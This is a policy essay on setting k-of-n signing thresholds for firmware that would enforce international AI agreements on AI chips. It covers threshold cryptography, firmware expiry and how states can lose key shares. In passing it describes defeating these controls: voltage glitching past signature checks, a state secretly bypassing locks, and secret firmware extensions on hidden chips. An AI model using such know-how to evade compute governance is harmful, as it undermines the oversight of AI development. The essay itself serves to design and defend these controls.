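# Choosing the signing threshold when AI chip key holders may disappear

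## What the signing keys control and what k of n means

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Several researchers have proposed using these chips to enforce international agreements about AI. Each chip would carry rules about what it may compute, and would accept new rules only after enough states had approved them with cryptographic signatures. A *holder* is a state or group of states entitled to take part in signing, and its *share* is its signing power. The *threshold* is the number of holders who must approve. It is written k of n, meaning that any k of the n holders can produce a valid approval.

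If k is too low, a few states acting together, or a thief with a few stolen keys, could rewrite the rules for every chip under the agreement. If k is too high, a war or coup that removes a few holders could leave the rest unable to sign anything. The harm in either case depends on what the signing keys control, which is nearly everything the chip does.

### Why a chip runs only signed firmware

Firmware is the code that runs a device's components, underneath the operating system and the user's programs. Anyone who can replace it can remove the limits it imposes, so chip makers build their chips to check firmware's digital signature before running it. To sign a firmware file, the maker runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the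 public key can't be used to make a new one.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page sets out the sequence for two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell. A small security processor starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. The driver on the host computer sends it a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and only then starts that firmware, which authenticates and launches the program that manages the GPU. (A public key that arrives in the same message as the firmware proves nothing alone, since a forger could send one too. A chip also needs something permanent to compare it with, usually a key or the hash of a key that the factory has fixed in the silicon.)

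NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU boots only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes the same arrangement on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, where a control processor checks at boot for a signature made with the manufacturer's root key. Both arrangements are 1 of 1, meaning that one signature is required and only the manufacturer can make it.

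Whoever signs the firmware can change everything above it. For example, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a licensing scheme that a firmware update could deliver. A regulator signs small files, each of which allows one particular chip a certain number of clock cycles. The chip counts down and halts at zero unless it has another licence. It checks that a licence is genuine using the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. The manufacturer could therefore take control of licensing away from the regulator with a single release that contains a different public key or drops the licence check altogether.

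A thief with the manufacturer's key could do the same, and Petrie points out that a cooperative employee could add a backdoor without any theft. He suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved list. That would protect the licences, but the firmware key underneath would still be a single key held by one company.

A signature also stays valid if the signed release turns out to contain a flaw. Chip owners can keep using that release until someone installs a fixed version and advances a counter on the chip that blocks older version numbers. Attackers can also defeat the signature check physically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes voltage glitching, in which an attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the power supply at the exact moment of the check, so that an unprotected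 chip accepts the firmware. No choice of k helps against this, so shared signing also needs physical protection.

### The flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is probably the most detailed published design for putting a chip's firmware under the control of several states. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for compliance firmware that multiple parties would renew through periodic updates, for example with a multisignature. A three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, followed in April 2025.

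*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that places a second, simpler processor, the *guarantee processor*, beside the AI chip. Instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can check what the chip is doing and sign statements about it without revealing the details, for instance that a training run stayed under some amount of computation. If its firmware contains a ruleset, it can also block work that breaks the rules. Both processors and their memory sit inside a tamper-resistant *secure enclosure*. When sensors detect tampering, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and it can optionally blow enough microscopic fuses on the AI chip to ruin it. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

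The design would be open source because rival states would have to trust the hardware that checks the signatures. They can't easily trust current products. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside study of the security system on NVIDIA's GPUs, found that the system is hard to check comprehensively because some components are closed and public specifications are missing.

The signing threshold matters most for flexHEG devices that enforce a ruleset. A device could instead only verify claims, and its updates could then be voluntary, because each claim would show which version of the rules it refers to. For devices that enforce rules, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a basic configuration in which a small set of "approvers", major states or groups of states, must all sign each firmware update. The factory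 writes the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each update expires after a period such as three months unless some fraction of the approvers has signed an extension. When an update expires, the device locks down or returns to a restrictive baseline ruleset.

The stored public keys determine who counts as a holder. In the flexHEG design, an approved update can change them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes hardwiring the public keys for usage licences into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each of which stops some essential operation when no licence arrives. Hardwiring prevents misconfiguration after manufacture, but if a state ceased to exist, nobody could replace its key on chips already made.

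All of this is a proposal. Petrie and colleagues call it technically ambitious and expect early versions to compromise on security. According to the 2024 memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption, which falls far short of firmware that several governments sign. They roughly estimate that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, starting from when a manufacturer begins work. If work had begun in April 2025, this would have happened at the end of 2028 at the earliest, although retrofitted parts could come sooner.

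As of October 2026, no government or manufacturer appears to have adopted shared international signing, and the documented practice among manufacturers is still for one company to control one root key. A private pilot could exist, but such a scheme is meant to reassure rival states, so its participants would have little reason to keep it secret for long.

### Counting to k

Petrie and Aarne write out the k-of-n check as a short program. The guarantee processor holds a number k and a list of authorised signers, each with its public key. It hashes the proposed firmware and goes through the submitted signatures one at a time. It discards any from a name that is not on the list, and any further signature from a holder it has already counted, then tests the rest against the stored keys. Once k different holders have passed, it accepts the update. (Without the rule about repeats, a single holder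 could submit its own signature k times.)

One device can have several thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a fixed range.

Two properties describe how well a threshold works. *Safety* means that nobody can get anything signed without proper authority. *Liveness* means that the holders can produce every properly authorized signature in time. In computer science, liveness often requires only that something happen eventually, but firmware that expires sets a deadline.

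If a chip requires signatures from all three key holders, A, B and C (3 of 3), safety is as strong as it can be, because a thief has to capture every key and no two states can impose rules on the third. But this threshold also gives the weakest liveness. If a fire destroys B's only key, A and C can't sign anything, even if they agree. With a threshold of 2 of 3, A and C can still sign after the fire, although they can't lose another key. However, they could also have signed over B's objection before the fire, and a thief needs only two keys.

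Any k holders can make a change, and any n−k+1 holders can block one. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at n−k, which is one too few, because if n−k holders withhold their signatures, the remaining k can still make the change. Under 2 of 3, n−k is 1, but a state with one vote cannot block a change.

The disagreement over 3 of 3 versus 2 of 3 is really about whether a single state should have a veto. Aarne and Petrie argue that major states will insist on one because no mechanism can ensure that rules are neutral. A majority could, for example, write a ruleset that throttles a type of chip that only one state uses much, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. But under unanimity, new rules have to satisfy the approver least worried about the risk. Agreement also takes longer with more approvers, which is a problem when the technology moves quickly. Aarne and Petrie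 also allow that some states might want a supermajority to be able to overrule any one of them, as a guard against concentrated power, if each is unsure whether it would be the one overruled.

The threshold also applies to updates that change the signing rule itself. In the flexHEG design, an update can change the list of signers or the number of signatures that future updates need. Under 2 of 3, A and C could sign firmware that removes B from the list and sets the rule to 2 of 2. B's only protection against this is k, as with any other new rule, unless the designers make part of the logic impossible to update. But nobody could then patch a flaw in that part.

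The chip checks only signatures, so it cannot distinguish three made under duress from three made after a parliamentary vote. When a signature is missing, the chip also cannot distinguish *loss*, where the holder cannot sign, from *refusal*, where the holder could sign but will not. The threshold may be there to let a state with a legitimate objection refuse. A destroyed key has the same effect on the chip as a refusal, even though no one intended it.

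### Separate keys or one split key

A k of n scheme can be built in two ways. In the simpler one, which the program above uses, each holder makes its own key pair, and the chip stores all n public keys and counts the valid signatures. In the other, the whole group has a single key pair. The holders divide the private key among themselves so that any k of them can sign with it, and the chip stores one public key and checks one signature, as it does today.

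The mathematics of dividing a key goes back to 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published *How to Share a Secret*. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k−1. Shamir's method makes the secret the value of such a polynomial at zero, chooses the other coefficients at random, and gives each holder one point. A 2-of-3 example can use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, with a secret of 7 and a random slope of 4. The three holders then receive the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. The first two holders can recover the secret by doubling the first value and subtracting the second, which gives 0 − 4 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 corresponds to exactly one line through that holder's point, and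 all these lines are equally likely. The same holds for any k−1 holders.

The naive way to sign is for k holders to bring their pieces to one machine and rebuild the private key there. That machine then briefly holds the whole key. Anyone who copies the key can sign alone from then on, which lowers the threshold to one without anybody noticing.

Threshold signing avoids rebuilding the key. A Shamir secret is a weighted sum of the pieces, x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ, where the weights λ depend only on which holders take part (in the example they are 2 and −1). The core of a Schnorr signature, a common type, is also a sum, s = r + cx, where x is the private key, r is a one-time random number and c is a hash that covers the message. Each holder i can therefore pick its own random rᵢ and compute sᵢ = rᵢ + cλᵢxᵢ in its own building. These partial results add up to r + cx, an ordinary signature under the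 group's key, and no holder has revealed its piece. Real protocols add safeguards against a participant who chooses rᵢ dishonestly. Cryptographers have also built threshold versions of RSA and ECDSA signatures, though ECDSA took more effort because its formula is not a plain sum. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that no dealer ever has all of it.

In both constructions, a thief needs k shares, and signing stops when fewer than k holders remain. The constructions differ in what outsiders can see and in what it takes to change the membership.

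With separate keys, anyone can tell who signed. Petrie and Aarne note that a holder's signature easily proves that it approved an update, but proving that it did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device containing its private key. A joint Schnorr signature doesn't even show who approved the update, since it looks the same whichever k holders made it. States that want to hold one another to account would have to keep separate records of who signed.

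Replacing a holder is easier with a split key, because the remaining holders can issue new shares among themselves without changing the public key on the chips. With separate keys, every chip needs an update with a new list of keys. A split key would have a considerable advantage where keys are hardwired, as in Petrie's off-switch.

The published designs tend to use separate keys, and this seems the better default for states that distrust one another. Each state can generate its key at home on its own equipment, and it can sign without joining a protocol with its rivals. A guarantee processor can easily store nine public keys instead of one. Another reason for separate keys is that threshold versions of quantum-resistant signatures are less mature than threshold Schnorr or RSA. Petrie and Aarne want quantum-resistant signatures because quantum computers could break the schemes in common use.

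### Nine holders in three blocs

Three holders are too few to show what happens when a war or a sanctions regime removes several at once. Suppose instead that nine states hold one share each, and the chip accepts any k of the nine. The states form three blocs of three (A1 to A3, B1 to B3 and C1 to C3). No treaty or published design proposes this hypothetical arrangement. It uses nine states mainly because the combinations can still be counted by hand.

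The members of a bloc are allies that buy equipment from the same suppliers and would probably fight on the same side, so the group could lose two or three shares in a single event. These ties could also help an attacker, or a dominant ally, capture those shares together.

Under a plain count, a signer's bloc doesn't matter, but other rules could take it into account. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states might act as one collective approver. Applied to the nine holders, that idea could mean that all three blocs must sign, and that a bloc signs when two of its three members do. Six signatures, two from each bloc, would then be enough, but six from blocs A and B alone would not. A plain 6-of-9 rule accepts both sets. If one state disappears from each bloc, signing continues under either rule. If B1 and B2 disappear, the bloc rule stops all signing even though seven holders remain, while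 the plain rule still has one signature to spare.

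## What happens to the chips when too few holders sign

When too few holders can sign, a chip keeps running the valid firmware it already has until that firmware imposes a limit. The harm therefore depends on what the designers have programmed the chip to do when no new signature arrives.

There are four main options when too few holders sign. The chip can keep its old rules indefinitely, lock when its firmware expires, or return to a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of permitted uses. Or a smaller number of holders can sign a *lifetime extension*, which keeps the current firmware valid for longer without changing its rules. These options can be compared by how they would affect data centres, security patches and the holders' ability to respond to a new danger if signing stopped for one month or for good.

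Permanently losing too many holders is hard to reverse, because changing the list of holders takes k signatures like any other update. Once fewer than k holders remain, they can't appoint replacements. A factory could write a new list into new chips, but this wouldn't change the list in chips already in data centres.

### Firmware that never expires

If firmware never expires, a one-month loss of signing has no effect on data centres. A security patch or a new restriction arrives up to a month late, which matters only if someone exploits the flaw or the danger develops in the meantime.

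If too many key holders are lost permanently, data centres still run normally until their hardware wears out, but nobody can repair the firmware. The first serious flaw that an attacker finds stays open on every chip of that type. The remaining holders also can't tighten the rules, so if a new training method turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to fall back on inspections, laws or cutting the power to data centres.

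The frozen chips would matter less over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Governance could then start again on newer chips if states could agree on who should hold the keys.

Firmware that never expires has a drawback even when every key holder is present to sign updates. Chip owners can decline any update that restricts them, so in practice the rules only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet. They think it could suit an agreement that starts out very strict, perhaps after a major AI incident, and loosens as people learn which workloads are safe.

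Another option is to require owners, under threat of retaliation, to prove which version of the rules their chips are running. But if chips can go back to an older version, an owner can prove that it has installed the new rules and then restore the old ones. If chips can't go back, a state that owns chips can still delay its own update until the others have installed theirs, and during the delay it alone can break the new rules.

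### Firmware that expires and locks the chip

The owner loses this choice when updates expire. In the flexHEG design, each update specifies a lifetime, and a clock inside the device measures it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about one month for the earliest versions, so that the holders can fix bugs quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable.

Several other proposals also make chips depend on regular approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that shut down or slow severely once they have used up a fixed computing budget. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips throttle themselves unless a verifier regularly signs a confirmation that they comply, so a data centre that breaks the rules soon becomes useless. The same would happen just as quickly to a compliant data centre if the verifier lost its key.

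How early the holders renew determines whether a month without signing locks any chips. Suppose that each firmware release lasts three months from signing, and that the holders sign the next one only when the last one expires. If signing then fails for a month starting at a random moment, the release has a one-in-three chance of expiring during that month. If it does, the chips stay locked for two weeks on average. If the holders instead sign a new three-month release every month, the newest release always has at least two months left, so a month without signing locks no chips as long as owners install each release promptly.

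Early renewal makes new rules take effect more slowly, because an owner who dislikes a stricter update can keep using the previous release until it expires. This takes two to three months with monthly releases. On the quarterly schedule it takes between zero and three months, with an average of six or seven weeks. An owner can ignore a new rule for as long as the chips can keep working without new signatures. Petrie and Aarne favour short operating licences for the same reason, although very frequent renewal is a burden on data centres.

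After a permanent loss, every chip locks within three months and stays locked. The chips in Petrie's off-switch design would stop much sooner, because he suggests licences that last for days. He considers that long enough to restore contact by satellite or by carrying a storage device to the site. (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes delivering licences on a physical drive, for chips with no internet connection.) The allowance on Petrie's chips returns to zero whenever they power on, so a data centre that lost electricity while waiting for a new licence couldn't restart. He warns that an attacker who destroyed all the authorisation keys would disable the chips permanently.

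A gap in signing can do a little less harm if the device counts operations instead of days. Its owner can then stretch the remaining allowance by running the chip less. Petrie and Aarne treat this as a risk, because an owner could secretly save up usage time. During a gap, though, it would let a data centre keep its most important services going.

Nobody can patch a locked chip without the missing signatures. An unpatched flaw does little harm while the chip runs nothing, unless the flaw lets someone undo the lock. Locking is also an effective but indiscriminate response to a new danger, since it stops a hospital's diagnostic system along with a reckless training run. The worst case is a state that has secretly bypassed the mechanism on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a state could increase its advantage by refusing to sign, because everyone else's chips would lock while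 its own kept running.

### A baseline ruleset

Expiry is less drastic if the chips return to a baseline ruleset. In the one Petrie and colleagues describe, a small cluster of chips might be allowed to run anything, provided that the guarantee processors could confirm its size and that its outside connection was too slow for it to be part of a larger cluster. Larger clusters could run only workloads that some authority had signed as safe, such as common scientific simulations, or answering users' queries with a particular model with particular safeguards.

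During a one-month loss of signing, a data centre that served approved models would be little affected, but a large training run would have to stop if the firmware expired. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips intended for deployment could run on the baseline all the time, with owners applying for a licence only for development. No loss of signing would affect those chips. A permanent loss, however, would freeze the list of approved workloads if the same holders were responsible for it. Data centres could keep serving the models already on it, but nobody could add a better one, and frontier development on these chips would end.

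The baseline is weaker on security patches because nobody can reliably force owners to install them. A bug in the baseline might therefore stay there for good, even with every holder present. The authorities also can't withdraw their signature from a model that looked safe when they signed it but later turns out to be dangerous. A baseline would therefore protect fairly well against dangers from new, large training runs, but poorly against dangers discovered in models already in use.

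Deciding how much a baseline should allow is also difficult. According to Petrie and Aarne, a generous baseline leaves little for the agreement to govern, and a very strict one is almost the same as having none. They consider a baseline very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG, though designers could perhaps add one later. The first chips would probably have to rely on lifetime extensions to avoid locking.

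### Extending the current firmware

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, the lower threshold for extensions, such as a majority, applies whether or not any holder is absent. For the nine holders, this could mean 9 of 9 for new firmware and 5 of 9 for an extension. Losing one holder would stop all firmware changes, but the chips would keep running until five holders had gone.

As long as five holders can sign, data centres run normally, whether the others are gone for a month or permanently. Extensions also let the holders make each release expire after one month, so that a new rule takes effect quickly. If they fail to agree on a new release, they can extend the old one.

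However, an extension can't fix flaws in the firmware, because a security patch is new firmware and needs all nine signatures. If one holder were away for a month, the patch would be delayed by a month. If one holder disappeared permanently, the other eight could only keep renewing code that might have a known flaw.

Petrie and Aarne's idea of setting different thresholds for different kinds of update would partly help. A chip can check that a number in a settings file lies within a permitted range, so the designers could, for example, let a majority of key holders reduce the maximum size of a training run. But a chip can't readily check whether a new program only fixes a flaw or also changes the rules, so a lower threshold for patches could easily become a lower threshold for all updates.

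The eight remaining holders could still respond to a new danger in one crude way, by letting the firmware expire. If four of them withheld their signatures, the other four would be too few to extend it.

An extension also only partly solves the problem of a state that has found a way around the mechanism. That state could no longer lock its rivals' chips by refusing to sign, but it could still veto the patch that would close the loophole. Aarne and Petrie warn that it might then be the only state free of the rules, and that others might take drastic and destabilising action to prevent this. This is one reason they think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, if verification were enough to address the risks. Without locks on their chips, the other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating.

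### Unanimity or a supermajority for changes

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless prefer to require unanimity for changes, because a majority might turn the rules against one major state. They expect this problem to remain even if states have different numbers of votes, because each major state would bargain for enough votes to block a change alone. Adding approvers protects better against abuse, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate high risk and block new restrictions.

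The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a unanimity rule of this kind. It enters into force only after all 44 states on a list have ratified it (UNODA, *History of the Treaty*). By the end of August 2026, thirty years after its adoption, 179 states had ratified it. But nine of the 44 had not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

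With a supermajority threshold such as 8 of 9, a state exploiting a loophole couldn't block the patch by itself, and losing one holder wouldn't end all repairs. Aarne and Petrie's condition for states to accept such a rule is that each is unsure whether it would be the one outvoted. That seems hard to meet, since the states that lead in AI know they are the most likely targets.

A baseline ruleset could make a supermajority easier to accept, because a state that lost a vote could let its firmware expire and operate under the baseline instead of adopting the new rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major state, because it would have to give up frontier research indefinitely. They also consider building in limits on future rules, but a chip would need a precise technical test for something like "this rule does not disadvantage a particular state", and it is hard to see how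 anyone could write one.

If the old rules remain adequate for years, a veto on changes does little harm, and the protection against being outvoted is worth having. But if researchers keep finding flaws, or AI develops so quickly that the rules need frequent revision, one absent or obstructive holder can do great harm by blocking a unanimous vote. The second situation seems more likely, since the case for updateable firmware rests on the expectation of rapid change.

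### How many holders should be able to extend

If an extension needs many signatures, a few approvers can threaten to let the firmware expire unless their demands are met. Aarne and Petrie give the example of three major states or blocs. If an extension needs a majority, which is two of the three, any two can together refuse to sign until the third meets their demands.

The threat to refuse to sign grows stronger as holders disappear. Under a 5-of-9 rule, once four holders have gone, all five survivors have to sign every extension, so any one of them can make demands alone. Carrying out the threat would lock the state's own chips too, so it is most credible from a state that depends less on AI than its rivals do, or that has a way around the lock. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome such leverage, because a group of states could use it to insist on a fairer distribution of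 AI's benefits or higher safety standards.

If an extension needs few signatures, a few holders could extend old firmware in secret. Suppose one signature is enough. In early March, all nine states that hold keys learn of a new danger and sign a stricter ruleset. The old firmware is due to expire at the end of the month. State A1 installs the stricter version in the data centres that other states know about. For chips in a hidden data centre, it signs an extension of the old firmware until June, and it can do the same again in June. The extension is valid, and nothing on those chips shows that a newer ruleset exists. The other eight states follow the stricter rules and believe that A1 does too.

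Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies that states could combine. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension. Under a 5-of-9 rule, A1 would need four accomplices, so its own bloc of three would not be enough. But a higher threshold brings back the risk of hostage-taking.

As another remedy, chips could prove remotely which firmware they have loaded, with protection against returning to an older version. This would expose a secret extension on any chip that other states could check. But A1 might claim that the chips in its hidden data centre had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest elsewhere that if chips also needed individual operating licences, the authorities could restore confidence by verifiably denying licences to missing chips. That would work only while enough holders remained to issue licences to all the other chips.

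The remaining remedy is to prevent an approver from signing two conflicting documents. Each approver's private key could sit inside its own guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or timestamp to everything it signed and keep a record. After signing the stricter ruleset, the device would not sign an overlapping extension of the old one. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. One difficulty is that this conflicts with protecting keys against loss. If a state keeps a spare copy of its key in case of fire, it can use the copy to produce signatures that are missing from the first device's record, unless both devices share one reliable record.

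### A veto over all operation

Aarne and Petrie also discuss whether a veto over chip operation might be desirable. If any approver could stop the whole industry by refusing to sign, AI development would continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. One could see this as fair for a technology that might have global and even existential consequences. They think a veto would be most feasible if designers could separate the chips used for research and development from those that run finished models, especially in critical systems. A missing signature would then stop research, while the other chips would return to a baseline ruleset that forbids development.

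Such a veto could also reassure states that are falling behind. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licences. A narrower version, which would be harder to build, would let a bloc veto only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments of existing models. They don't expect blocs to use the veto regularly. It would give lagging states bargaining power to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

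The argument so far assumes that a missing signature is an objection, but a war might have destroyed an approver's only key. If signing had to be unanimous, the surviving approvers couldn't remove the missing one from the list on existing chips. Someone who thinks it is usually safer to err toward pausing AI development might accept this accidental veto for a month. A permanent loss would amount to a ban on frontier development that no state had chosen and none could lift. States that could make their own chips would have a strong reason to make them without the mechanism, and other states would have a reason to break the locks. The case for a veto over all chip operation is therefore much weaker unless the agreement has a way to replace a holder that no longer exists.

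## How a state can lose its share

A holder can stop signing even though the state behind it still exists. Its key may have burned, its officials may be in prison, or other states may have made it illegal for their companies to work with it. These cases differ in whether the share still exists, who controls it, and whether the other holders may lawfully deal with that holder.

What a chip will accept depends on whether the holder's key still exists and who controls it. If the key no longer exists, neither the holder nor an enemy can sign with it. If someone steals the key, the chip accepts the thief's signature as the holder's. The chip checks a sanctioned state's signature like any other, but whether it is lawful to deal with that state matters to those involved, such as the engineers who run a joint signing and the company that distributes the firmware.

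One event can change several answers in turn. A coup might begin as a struggle for control of the key, lead other states to cut off dealings with the country, and end with an official destroying the key to keep it from the new government. The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of event, though exceptions are easy to find.

| Event | Sudden? | Reversible? | Visible to others? | Likely to become capture? |
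|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fails or burns | Yes | Only with a spare copy | Often not until the next signing | No |
| Custodians die | Yes | If someone else can unlock the key | Usually | No |
| Captors detain custodians | Yes | If they are freed in time | Sometimes | Yes, through coercion |
| Foreign army occupies the state | Over days or weeks | Sometimes, after years | Yes, but the key's fate may not be | Yes |
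| Other states impose sanctions | Often, after warnings | Yes, if those states agree | Yes | Seldom |
| State withdraws from the agreement | No, usually months of notice | Often | Yes | Partly: an outsider keeps a working vote |
| Rival governments claim the state | Often | Yes, but it can take years | Yes, but not always who has the key | Yes |
| State dissolves | Over months | Rarely | Yes | Possibly, if a successor has the hardware |

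### Failed hardware and missing people

Governments often keep important signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs internally and is designed never to release the key. Many of these modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, so a false alarm can destroy a key.

When a state loses its key, the other holders may not notice. Under a 9-of-9 rule they would find out at the next signing, but under a 5-of-9 rule the same five states could sign every extension for years while the other four keys failed one by one, and nobody would find out until one of the five dropped out. Asking every holder to sign a harmless test message each month would reveal such failures early. A state that has lost its key may prefer to hide the loss, because rivals who think it is merely refusing to sign may offer it concessions, at least until they ask it to sign.

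A state can also lose its share by losing the people who can unlock it. If three officials each know part of the code that unlocks the module, and nobody else does, losing them has the same effect as losing the module. In April 2010 a plane crash near Smolensk killed Poland's president, the governor of its central bank, the chief of its general staff and the commanders of its armed services. Under Poland's constitution, the speaker of parliament became acting president the same day, but a successor would not know a code that only the previous official had memorised.

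Detention is more dangerous than death, because captors can force a prisoner to hand over the code. It can also leave outsiders guessing. In August 1991, officials who were trying to depose Mikhail Gorbachev confined him to his holiday house in Crimea and cut its communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. For about three days, other governments couldn't be sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. (Cryptocurrency companies have had smaller versions of both problems, when the one person with the keys died or went to prison.)

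### Possession without control

An occupying army may take the building, the module and the staff together. The share is captured if possessing them is enough to sign with it, and lost otherwise.

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the world's third-largest arsenal. Ukraine took administrative control of the forces that looked after them, but the launch codes and command system remained in Moscow. Ukraine's leaders claimed they could block a launch from their soil. Ukrainian engineers, some of whom had built Soviet missiles, might eventually have replaced the controls, though experts disagree about how long that would have taken. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, other compensation and security assurances. The last of them left for Russia in June 1996.

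A signing module in occupied territory would be in a similar position if its unlock codes were elsewhere. The rightful holder would lose the share immediately. The occupier would not yet have captured it, but could take the module to a laboratory and work on it for years. The safest course for the other holders is to assume the occupier will eventually capture the share, and to remove the key from the chips' list while they still have the k signatures to do so.

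Other kinds of property are easier to protect. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States froze Kuwait's assets so that Iraq couldn't take them, and it later let the exiled government use them. The United States could do this by order because American banks held the assets, but freezing a key on chips around the world requires the same signatures as any other update.

When a state dissolves, there is also the problem of who inherits its key. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations within days, with the support of most of the other former republics. When Yugoslavia broke up, the UN refused to let Serbia and Montenegro continue its membership, and the two republics joined as a new member in 2000. A signing key is harder to pass on than a seat because, if several successor states have copies, any of them can sign as the old state and the chips cannot identify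 which one did.

Estonia has taken precautions against losing its territory. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps copies of essential government databases, including its land and population registers, in a data centre there. Estonia calls this a data embassy, and the agreement gives the premises protections like those of an embassy, so the Luxembourg authorities can't enter without Estonia's permission. A state could store key material abroad in the same way, which would let the share survive an occupation. (Bringing it back into use is a separate problem.)

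However, the host country then has to decide whose instructions to follow. After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia and the other two Baltic states in 1940, for example, Britain froze the gold they kept at the Bank of England. Britain never recognised the annexation in law, but in the late 1960s it sold the gold and used the money to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. It replaced the gold in 1992, after the three states had regained independence.

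### Two governments and one share

The Bank of England stores about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. Since 2019 it has been in a similar dispute over who may give instructions for that gold.

Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won Venezuela's presidential election in May 2018, but the British government considered the election deeply flawed. In January 2019 the National Assembly declared Juan Guaidó interim president, and Britain recognised him the following month. Venezuela's central bank then had two rival boards, one appointed by each man, and each claimed the sole right to instruct the Bank of England. Venezuela's highest court ruled that the law behind Guaidó's appointments was void.

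The UK Supreme Court held in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) that British courts must accept their own government's statement about who is a foreign head of state. The courts therefore couldn't question Guaidó's appointments unless they gave effect to the Venezuelan rulings against him. But they couldn't follow those rulings to the extent that the rulings relied on Guaidó not being president. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide what effect, if any, the rulings still had.

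Guaidó's interim government disbanded before the courts had settled the matter. The law firm Linklaters explains in *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* that Britain withdrew its recognition of him in January 2023 but didn't recognise Maduro either. Later that year, the Court of Appeal held that Guaidó's acts while Britain recognised him still counted as acts of a foreign state. If courts treated firmware approvals the same way, signatures a government made while it was recognised would remain lawful after other states stopped recognising it.

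Venezuela did not regain access to its gold after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. According to City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*, the British foreign secretary told Parliament that Britain would not recognise the new leadership, although the United States was open to working with it. In August the interim government and part of the opposition agreed to seek the gold's return together. The gold was still in London on 28 November, when it was worth about US$3.6 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold* (2026). Venezuela's ruling party had just announced that a British official would visit Caracas, and that three government and three opposition representatives would then travel to London.

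If Venezuela had been a holder with its key in Caracas, Maduro's officials could have kept signing throughout, and every chip, including those in Britain, would have counted their signatures. Guaidó could not have signed anything. Britain's recognition, on which the Bank of England based its decision, would not have helped him, because a chip counts signatures from whoever has the key.

But if Venezuela had left its only key with a foreign custodian, the custodian would have been in the Bank's position. The share would have been unusable for more than seven years, long enough for firmware with a three-month lifetime to expire about thirty times. The other holders would also have struggled to agree on a replacement key, since even Britain and the United States disagreed in early 2026 about whom to deal with.

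Courts can put disputed property in neutral hands. In a related case, Deutsche Bank asked an English court to appoint receivers for the proceeds of a gold swap with Venezuela's central bank. The receivers held about US$120 million in 2023, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch (respondent) v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2023). A receiver could protect a disputed share from capture, but probably could not vote on a country's behalf about the rules for AI chips, so the share would still be unavailable for signing.

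### What sanctions do to a joint signature

Sanctions leave the key intact and in the right hands. They affect whether people in other countries may have anything to do with it.

UN Security Council sanctions bind every member state, but each of the five permanent members can veto them. A powerful holder is therefore more likely to face sanctions from a group of rival states than from the UN. Companies in some countries may then be unable to deal with that holder, while companies elsewhere continue to do so.

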